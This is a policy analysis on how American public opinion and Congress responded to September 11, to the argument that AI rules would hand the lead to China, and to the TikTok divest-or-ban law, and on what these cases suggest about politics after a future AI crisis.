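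How closely people follow politics also seems to matter. The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, describes Jonathan Ladd's analysis of a survey that interviewed the same people in 2000 and 2002. Less politically aware people warmed to Bush whatever they thought about defence policy. Better-informed people warmed to him less, and how much they warmed depended on whether they already shared his views on defence. Adam Berinsky argued in 2009, from surveys covering the Second World War to Iraq, that people mostly take their view of a war from politicians they trust. In 2004 he told some people who had wrongly guessed the number of American deaths in Iraq the correct figure, and this made little difference to their support for the war.

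A foreign threat probably would no longer unite the two parties as it did in 2001. An analysis of 71 security crises between 1873 and 2015 measured how differently Republicans and Democrats in Congress spoke about the country that had triggered each one, and found no consistent sign that a crisis brought them together. Among the public, Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 show that the gap between the parties in approval of the president narrowed during crises, but about half of that effect had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later.

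The same research included a June 2019 experiment on 2,500 American adults, most of whom read a summary of American intelligence reports about China. When the summary was attributed to "nonpartisan experts", the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how threatening they found China was about a third as large as among people who read nothing. When the same summary was attributed to the Trump administration, the gap doubled because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not. Neither version noticeably reduced the parties' dislike of each other.

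Researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Republicans and Democrats, and added a version in which the warning came from the Biden administration. This time, support for a tougher line on China rose in both parties, whoever delivered the warning. By then both parties saw China as a threat, so neither had much reason to reject the message. An AI crisis that officials blamed on China might therefore unite the parties on punishing China, even if they still disagreed about the president and about regulating American companies.

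### Threat, anxiety and civil liberties

After September 11, people who felt that the country was in danger did not all want the same response. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002 for *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*. They distinguished perceived threat (concern about future attacks) from anxiety (how often people felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened). Eighty-six per cent were at least somewhat concerned about another attack soon, but only 18 per cent said the attacks had shaken their sense of safety a great deal. Threat and anxiety were related but distinct, with a correlation of 0.57.

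Perceived threat and anxiety had opposite effects on support for war. For an otherwise average white male independent, moving from low to high perceived threat raised the probability of supporting more military action by 21 percentage points, while the same move in anxiety lowered it by 14 points. Huddy and colleagues explain that people who see a threat want to strike back, while anxious people avoid risks and may worry that a war would bring more attacks. Anxiety was highest around New York and among people who knew someone killed or hurt. Anxious people watched slightly more television news but knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and bin Laden.

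Perceived threat also raised support for surveillance at home, as the next table shows, while anxiety made no clear difference.

| Measure | Share in favour | Effect of high rather than low perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card | 56% | +24 points |
| Monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails | 31% | +16 points |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans | 29% | +23 points |

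These results are correlations, so some other difference between anxious and calm people could explain part of them. *The Political Consequences of Perceived Threat and Felt Insecurity* (2007) found that people who both felt insecure and perceived a threat were more likely to support the war in Afghanistan, tougher visa checks and limits on civil liberties. Fear may therefore not restrain people who also have an enemy in mind. An AI crisis without a clear enemy might produce more of the cautious kind of fear, which would favour a halt over retaliation, but surveys about al-Qaeda cannot test that.

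Whether people will give up freedoms for security also depends on whether they trust the government. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) surveyed Americans shortly after the attacks and found that those who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties, but people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up freedoms. Black Americans were more reluctant than white or Hispanic Americans, according to a news release from Michigan State University, where both researchers worked. More than half of those surveyed were concerned that a bioterrorist attack could directly affect them or their families, but Americans still supported most of the liberties the survey asked about.

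Trust in the federal government was at its highest just as Congress was writing its new laws. In March 2001, 30 per cent of Americans trusted the government to do what was right always or most of the time, as Hetherington and Nelson report. Two weeks after the attacks it was 64 per cent, by December it was 49 per cent, and by July 2002 it was close to its old level. In an ABC News poll in January 2002, 69 per cent trusted the government when the question mentioned national security and terrorism, but only 38 per cent did when it mentioned the economy, health care and education. Trust probably fell because people went back to judging the government on ordinary matters as the memory of the attacks faded.

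### The PATRIOT Act

John Ashcroft, the attorney general, sent Congress a draft anti-terrorism law on 19 September 2001 and urged it to act within days. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to what the administration wanted. The House passed the final version, the USA PATRIOT Act, by 357 votes to 66 on 24 October, and the Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1. Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. He had already declared a national emergency, which gave him other powers without a new vote.

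Congress could move so quickly because officials and legislators had already proposed much of the act in some form. Congress had rejected those proposals or let them stall.

| Provision | Before September 11 |
|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, in intelligence cases | The Clinton administration sought easier roving wiretaps in 1995. Congress allowed them in 1998, but only in criminal cases |
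| Court orders to record whom people contact online, with a low standard of proof | The Clinton administration proposed this in 2000 |
| Searches of which the suspect learns only later | Congress dropped a similar provision from a drugs bill in 2000 |
| New duties on banks to prevent money laundering | Bills stalled in 2000 and 2001 |

The hijackers were foreigners, but the new powers also applied to American citizens and companies. Banks had to verify their customers' identities, and phone companies and libraries could receive secret orders for their records. Police and prosecutors later used the delayed-notice searches mostly in drug cases. Many Americans blamed the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency for failing to stop the attacks, yet the FBI was one of the main beneficiaries of the new powers. Officials had persuaded Congress that the agencies failed because they lacked powers.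 An AI company whose product had failed to detect an attack would benefit from a similar argument.

Congress had set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made most of them permanent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using one provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, and in March 2020 it let the provision lapse, along with the one on roving wiretaps. The rally had faded by the autumn of 2003, but most of the law outlasted it, and the duties on banks remain in force.

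### The aviation security law

In late September 2001, almost eight in ten Americans told Gallup (2001) that airport security deserved a great deal or a moderate amount of blame for the attacks. If they had blamed only al-Qaeda, Congress might have left the airlines alone. Airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired contractors to do it cheaply. Government auditors had warned in 2000 that annual screener turnover exceeded 100 percent at many large airports. Congress had told regulators in 1996 to set standards for the contractors, but the final rules were still not in force on September 11.

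The Aviation and Transportation Security Act became law on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. It created the Transportation Security Administration, gave it a year to put federal employees at the checkpoints, and required airports to screen all checked bags for explosives. It also called for stronger cockpit doors and more armed marshals on flights, and added a fee to tickets. The Senate had passed an early version 100 to 0 on 11 October. House Republican leaders opposed a large new federal workforce, and on 1 November the House rejected the Senate's bill 218 to 214. The two chambers then agreed to use federal screeners but let airports apply for private ones later, and the House passed the result 410 to 9.

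The blame was only partly fair. Federal rules at the time let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches, so a diligent screener might still have let the hijackers through. Crews also expected hijackers to make demands and had instructions to cooperate. An industry can therefore face binding rules even when its failings explain only part of a disaster, as long as the public can see those failings.

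The September 11 attacks are the closest precedent for a foreign attack leading to rules on American companies, but the airlines had less reason to resist than AI developers would. Screening cost them money and earned them nothing, and they were largely glad to hand it over to the federal government. On 22 September, Congress had also given them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited what victims could claim from them in court. Unlike AI developers, the airlines could not argue that regulation would help a foreign rival get ahead, because foreign carriers flying from American airports faced the same checkpoints and al-Qaeda was not a competitor in aviation.

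### Blaming Iraq

Most Americans quickly came to suspect Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. In a Time/CNN poll on 13 September 2001, 78 per cent thought it likely that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was personally involved. Few named him when pollsters asked for a suspect without prompting. The United States had fought Iraq in 1991 and was still bombing it occasionally, so the accusation seemed plausible once somebody suggested it.

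That autumn, someone also posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators, killing five people. The sender was unknown, and some commentators and officials pointed to Iraq. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, but he killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove he was responsible. The government responded to the letters by tightening security regulations for laboratories that handled dangerous germs and by spending billions of dollars to accelerate research into those germs.

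Political scientists disagree about how much the administration created the belief that Iraq was behind September 11. Gershkoff and Kushner argue that about three-quarters of Americans supported the war in Iraq principally because the administration had convinced them that Saddam was linked to terrorism, especially al-Qaeda. Scott Althaus and Devon Largio argued in 2004 that the public already suspected him in the first days after the attacks, before the administration began making its case. The two accounts are compatible, because the suspicion came first and officials who repeatedly mentioned Iraq and September 11 together gave people little reason to drop it.

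The officials who wanted to remove Saddam had a policy ready, because the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 had made it American policy to support efforts to replace his government. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, argued for attacking Iraq at a meeting with Bush four days after the hijackings. Bush chose to begin with Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda was based. In October 2002 Congress authorised force against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The administration's main argument was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones, so the belief about September 11 cannot by itself explain the vote. But that belief made the war easier to present as self-defence.

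The invasion in March 2003 raised Bush's approval by 13 points, and Gallup (2003) found that this second rally was gone by July. The belief behind it lasted longer, and in an August *Washington Post* poll, 69 per cent of Americans said Saddam had probably been involved in the September 11 attacks. On 17 September, five months into the American occupation of Iraq, Bush said publicly that there was no evidence that he had been.

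## The argument that AI rules would hand the lead to China, 2017–2025

Many Americans suspected Iraq within days of September 11 because they already thought of it as an enemy. In AI policy, China is already seen as the rival. By the time of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, technology companies and their allies in Washington had been citing that rivalry for about seven years as a reason not to regulate American firms.

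### From China's plan to the White House's

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission's 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Companies that faced regulation concluded from the same rivalry that Washington should leave them alone.

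| Date | Who made the argument | What they opposed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook | Privacy rules that would hold back facial recognition |
| May 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer | Breaking up large technology companies |
| September 2021 | Twelve former national security officials | Antitrust bills in Congress |
| April 2023 | Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a defence contractor | A pause in AI development |
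| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests before release |
| January 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI | Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had just revoked |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and Google | State laws on advanced AI models |

Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In 2021, twelve former national security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would help China compete with the United States. Within a week they turned out to have ties to large technology companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. OpenAI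 mentioned China more than thirty times in its March 2025 submission to the White House, and also used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

Transformer and the AI Now Institute are critics of the industry and collected examples that fit their case. Their lists show who made the race argument but not how often it worked. Congress never passed the antitrust bills. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection in the veto message was that the bill singled out models by their size rather than by how people used them.

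People have also cited the rivalry with China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it when it cut China off from advanced chips in 2022. Sacks cites it to argue for selling American chips widely, so that the world does not come to depend on Chinese technology. Anthropic has cited it mostly to ask for tighter chip controls.

In July 2025 the White House made the race official policy. Its AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected a much stronger measure against those laws.

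### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The measure began as a 450-word provision in Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law that limited AI (Tuquero 2025, PolitiFact). The House passed the bill in May by 215 to 214. The Senate was using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes anything unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore replaced the ban with a condition that only states that held back from regulating AI would get certain federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure.

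Cruz put China at the centre of his case. He titled a May hearing "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). In late June Cruz said any Republican who voted to remove the ban would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

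The measure's other supporters were more concerned with the burden of complying with state laws than with China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects eleven endorsements from business groups, conservative organisations and a think-tank researcher. Only one supporter names China, although several mention American leadership, and five complain of a "patchwork" of state laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same complaint to Cruz in May.

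The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so four Republican defectors would have been enough to remove the ban if every Democrat opposed it. Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to fight it, and Rand Paul of Kentucky said he would support an amendment (The Texas Tribune, 2025). John Cornyn worried about its effect on a new AI law in Texas. According to Axios (2025), Republican opponents valued their states' existing AI rules and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against the ban.

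Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying a musician's voice without consent. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that spared some laws on child safety and artists' rights. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025, with Cruz voting in favor.

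That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, also said that hours before the vote, the ban had looked like it might survive.

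Senators could accept that the United States was in a race with China and still reject the ban. Cantwell had told Cruz's hearing in May that "we want to win against China", and Paul had argued in 2022 that dismantling big American technology firms would help China. Cruz was asking senators to give up laws that their states had already passed, with no federal rules in return. The ban also drew opposition from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued an American company over a chatbot that she said drove her 14-year-old son to suicide. She wrote that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

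The vote suggests that it is hard to remove existing rules with the race argument. It is weaker evidence that the argument would fail to block new ones, because senators did not have to vote for a federal AI law. According to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill in November 2025, and Trump backed them. Congress left it out again. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot repeal them.

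### What official texts treat as the danger

Governments may define the danger differently in their rules than people do in advertisements and speeches for or against regulation. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed laws, executive orders and strategies from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They start from securitization theory and ask what happens to a threat once officials have to write procedures for it.

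They moved a window of fifteen words through each text and counted how often two terms fell inside it together. Their score for a pair of terms compares that count with chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 when two terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they appear only together. Guo and Zhang then linked the associated terms into a network and measured how many links each term had and how well connected its neighbours were.

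| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
| Term with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Closest term to "safety" (score) | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

They conclude that the EU, the United States and China mean different things by "AI safety". The EU certifies products, the United States manages the reliability of systems sector by sector, and China protects social order. If so, Washington and Beijing could both call for "AI safety" after a disaster and still have little to negotiate about.

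Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement and that their data cover only three years. The American result is further weakened because "robustness" and "reliability", the two terms closest to "safety" in the American texts, each seem to occur near it only once and nowhere else in the collection. Each fills fifteen windows, and in the published counts a term that occurs sixteen times fills 240, or fifteen per use. The study also can't measure the race argument's influence, since "China", "race" and "competition" are all missing from its list of leading American terms.

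### Abiri's case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that AI matters for national security and asks whether removing AI rules would improve that security. He calls removing them the "Regulation Sacrifice", a policy based on the belief that each month gained does more for security than any oversight. He argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow development substantially, and being first brings more safety than danger.

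Abiri thinks leads in AI are short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. He thinks this happened because methods spread through published research, freely released models and researchers who change jobs. But a supporter of the race argument could reply that a small lead is easier to lose, so a modest delay would matter more.

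In the invented example for Tan's model of the race, described earlier, each side deploys once the prize reaches 12.5 if the winner takes all of it. If fast copying gave the runner-up 40 per cent of the prize, that threshold would rise to 62.5, the same level at which a planner who counted both sides' losses would deploy. Abiri's evidence would therefore be a reason for restraint, but only if both governments believed it.

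Abiri points out that the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Firms that tested products under the British financial regulator's supervision raised more money than others. Abiri also rejects the idea that Chinese companies face no rules. Beijing has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023 and held back Baidu's for about six months. These examples show that governments can regulate more efficiently and that China regulates too, but not that rules impose little burden. If leads last only months, a ten-month review or a six-month delay could use one up.

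Abiri's last objection is that racing makes everyone less safe. Without rules, he expects more AI-assisted hacking and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody controls. Each country's deregulation gives others a reason to follow, which he calls mutually assured deregulation. He sees a milder version in Beijing, where regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules but kept the controls on content. American rules alone would not remove these dangers, because a terrorist could still use a foreign model that anyone can download. His argument is therefore a stronger case for rules in both countries than for rules in one.

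### How much a lead matters and what rules would cost

In *AI Race*, an article on the China policy site ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch defend competition against the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. They distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, from an indefinite one with no finish line, such as the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914. In an indefinite race, a competitor must avoid falling behind at any point. Arbel and Tokson also think AI has no finish line, but they conclude that the race is an illusion and that a lead brings only modest benefits.

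The two sides disagree about what could happen during a short period of Chinese parity or advantage. Prasad and Welch fear that Xi Jinping, China's leader, might see a brief chance to attack Taiwan before the United States recovered. They also expect the first country with economically transformative AI to become much wealthier than its rivals, and wealth decided the Second World War by letting the richer side outproduce its enemy. Both claims are speculative, and the first would depend on much besides AI. According to an editor's note in the same article, the naval powers had invested too little in submarines, so a country can race hard and still build the wrong thing. Prasad and Welch conclude that the United States should extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming", a condition that a serious enough AI crisis might meet.

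Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts the race and estimates how much safety rules would slow the American side. The blog post considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results. The calculation runs as follows:

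- METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so a company might spend $25 million.
- Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth.
- People at AI laboratories suggested multiplying by ten to cover staff, complexity and delay, which gives 1 per cent.
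- The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent.

A 2 per cent cost would shrink a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). The post equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, a 2 per cent cost would shorten it by three to six days, and even a 10 per cent cost would shorten it by about two weeks to a month.

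By these figures, chip sales matter far more. The post cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times if smuggling continued, and only about twice if Washington allowed large direct sales. It notes that Sacks cited the race to oppose safety rules while working to loosen chip controls.

The estimate depends on informal guesses about budgets and delays, and it covers only light rules on the largest developers. The figure would be far higher than 2 per cent for a licensing system that held back each new model for six months. The post also warns that Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI decisions for discrimination, could slow adoption, the area where China is strongest. Cruz's ban would have covered that law as well as safety rules for large models, so the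 estimate addresses only part of his case.

### Why the argument matters before a crisis

After a crisis, legislators may have only weeks to decide what happened and what to do, as Congress did with the PATRIOT Act. They are likely to use explanations they already know. The race argument has been repeated for years and has financial backing and support in both parties. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Supporters of the race argument also have a remedy drafted, a ban on state AI laws whose text Congress has already debated.

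The argument's usefulness would depend on the crisis. It did little against Garcia, because nobody could plausibly connect her son's death to China. It would work much better if investigators found a Chinese server or suspected Chinese hackers, even with low confidence. Politicians who wanted regulation might then have to present it as a way to win the race, for example by requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft. SB 53 already makes developers report how they secure their models.

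Astral Codex Ten expects governments to overreact to an AI disaster, and suggests that even a small one could do to AI companies what September 11 did to aviation. But AI companies, unlike the airlines, could within hours point to a foreign competitor as a reason not to regulate them.

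## The TikTok divest-or-ban law, 2020–2026

In April 2024 Congress told ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned the video app TikTok, to sell TikTok's American business or lose the American market. Technology companies had been citing China as a reason to leave American firms alone, but Congress cited it as a reason to act quickly against a Chinese one. The bill became law 50 days after its introduction, about as long as Congress took to pass the PATRIOT Act after September 11, although no disaster had happened. Officials feared that the Chinese government could misuse the app's data and recommendation algorithm, but they never showed publicly that it had.

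### Why the 2020 orders failed

President Trump first tried to act without Congress against TikTok, which had more than 100 million American users. On 6 August 2020 he issued an order against the app under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president block dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency. He warned that Beijing could use TikTok to track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then barred app stores from offering TikTok after 27 September and barred other companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic after 12 November.

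These bans ran into limits that Congress had written into IEEPA. The 1977 text exempted personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress added the Berman amendment, which stops a president from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of information materials, "directly or indirectly". In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to such materials in any format or medium. The two measures are known as the Berman amendments.

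Three people who earned money from TikTok videos sued in Pennsylvania. The government argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses, not what users said to one another. On 30 October, in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all the bans. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2021), Judge Wendy Beetlestone considered the bans' effect, which would have been to stop Americans from exchanging videos on the app. She thought the government was ignoring the word "indirectly".

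Judge Carl Nichols, who heard TikTok's own lawsuit in Washington, had already blocked the app store ban hours before it was due to begin, and in December he blocked the rest. His opinion, in FindLaw's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, explains that IEEPA does not let the government restrict information materials. He gave the example of a newspaper, which officials might lawfully close for smuggling drugs alongside its papers but could not use IEEPA to close in order to keep out Russian propaganda. The Commerce Department had named propaganda as one of its targets and had described the data it wanted to keep from China as "text, images, video, and audio", and both counted as information materials. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Nichols did not doubt that TikTok was a security threat.

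A president could try to pass Nichols's test with an order aimed only at spying, but Beetlestone's test would still be an obstacle. No appeals court settled the matter, because President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021.

Trump had also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, using separate powers over foreign investment. ByteDance challenged that order, and in February 2021 a court paused the case so that the Biden administration could negotiate. For two years officials and ByteDance discussed an agreement that would protect American data without a sale, but the officials eventually decided it would not reduce the risk enough. The Berman amendments limit only what a president does under IEEPA, so Congress could still ban the app with a new law, subject to the Constitution.

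### Fifty days in Congress

In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal government devices, and ByteDance admitted that some employees had obtained American journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks. In March 2023 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, failed to reassure a House committee, and momentum for a ban was growing, according to CBS News' *TikTok CEO faces intense questioning from House committee* (2023). That month Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the RESTRICT Act, which would have let the Commerce Department review and prohibit a wide range of foreign technology. Critics warned that its vague wording could apply to ordinary American internet users, and the bill stalled.

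Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on China, then wrote a narrower bill that named ByteDance and TikTok. They worked on it quietly for months, with advice from the Justice Department, before introducing it.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Gallagher introduces the bill | |
| 7 March | The House Energy and Commerce Committee approves it | 50–0 |
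| 13 March | The House passes it | 352–65 |
| 20 April | The House passes a revised version inside a broader security bill | 360–58 |
| 23 April | The Senate passes it with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan | 79–18 |
| 24 April | Biden signs it | |

Only one of the three full-chamber votes, on 13 March, was on the TikTok bill alone. A senator who wanted to reject it in April would have had to vote against a $95 billion package, mostly for allies. The House had also given ByteDance longer to sell, to win over senators who thought the timetable too short. The committee's version, described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417*, allowed 180 days. The final law allowed 270, which moved the deadline past the presidential election.

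People in Washington credited several events with pushing the bill through. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, some legislators complained that TikTok showed young Americans far more pro-Palestinian than pro-Israeli videos. Senator Mitt Romney later said this helped explain the "overwhelming support" for the law. On the day of the committee vote, TikTok urged users in a message to call their representatives. Congressional offices received a flood of calls, some from children, and several members took it as proof that a foreign-owned app could mobilise Americans. Members had also heard classified briefings. These events help explain why the bill advanced in the spring of 2024, but the demand for a sale was almost four years old by then.

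Public support for a government ban fell, however, from 50 per cent of adults in March 2023 to 32 per cent in the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center surveys. In the terms of securitization theory, the officials who presented TikTok as a threat had little moral support from the public, but they won the formal support of Congress without needing a rally effect.

### What the law requires

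The full text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data* (2024). It forbids companies to distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States through an app store or an internet hosting service. An app can fall under this term in two ways:

- **By name.** The law lists ByteDance and TikTok, along with their subsidiaries and successors that a foreign adversary controls.
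- **By presidential decision.** The president can add an app that a foreign adversary controls if he finds it a significant threat to national security. He must first publish a notice and report to Congress. The app must have more than a million monthly users and let them post content that other users can see. Apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt.

Under the law, the foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as controlled by one of them if it has its headquarters there, if people or firms based there own at least 20 per cent of it, or if it is under their direction.

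An app store or host that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $5,000 for each American user who reached the app as a result. With TikTok's 170 million users, the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. Individual users face no penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban.

ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the president found would end foreign control of TikTok and rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The deadline was 19 January 2025. The president could extend it once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a buyer had in effect been found, that the sale had made significant progress, and that binding legal agreements were in place.

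### TikTok v. Garland

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge in December 2024. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the law a week later, two days before the deadline.

The outcome depended heavily on which level of scrutiny the judges applied. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law targets what people say, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the law passed, while the Supreme Court used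 intermediate scrutiny.

The government defended the law as a way to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data and from secretly altering what they saw. The Court upheld it on the data justification alone, which has nothing to do with the content of anyone's videos. TikTok had argued that Congress would not have passed the law if it had not been worried about manipulation. The Court disagreed, noting that the House report focused mostly on data and that no legislator seemed to have disputed the data risk. But Romney's remark suggests that content mattered more to some legislators than the ruling implies.

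TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to demand the app's user data because it had better ways to spy. The justices answered that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction, even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way. By the same reasoning, Congress could restrict Chinese products after an AI incident while investigators were still arguing about who had caused it.

The justices stressed that their holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but had "serious reservations" about treating the law as content-neutral. He praised the Court for not endorsing the manipulation argument, reasoning that what some people call covert manipulation others call editorial discretion. He also warned that a determined adversary might replace one surveillance app with another.

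### A year without enforcement

Biden said he would leave enforcement to Trump, who took office the day after the deadline and had promised to save the app (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised an order to protect it. Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), a law firm publication, says that many users had not noticed its absence by the time it returned.

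On his first day in office Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he renewed the instruction four times.

| Date of order | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The law allowed only one extension, which could have lasted no later than 19 April 2025, and Trump never made the certifications it required. Apple and Google did not put TikTok back in their app stores until 13 February, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, had assured them in writing that they would not be prosecuted. The companies had taken the threat of fines seriously even though two presidents had said they would not impose them.

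In December 2025 TikTok signed an agreement to create an American joint venture (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025). The deal closed on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi-backed investment company MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent that would have counted as foreign control. Most of the rest belongs to affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors. Oracle stores American users' data, and the joint venture oversees the algorithm, which ByteDance licenses to it.

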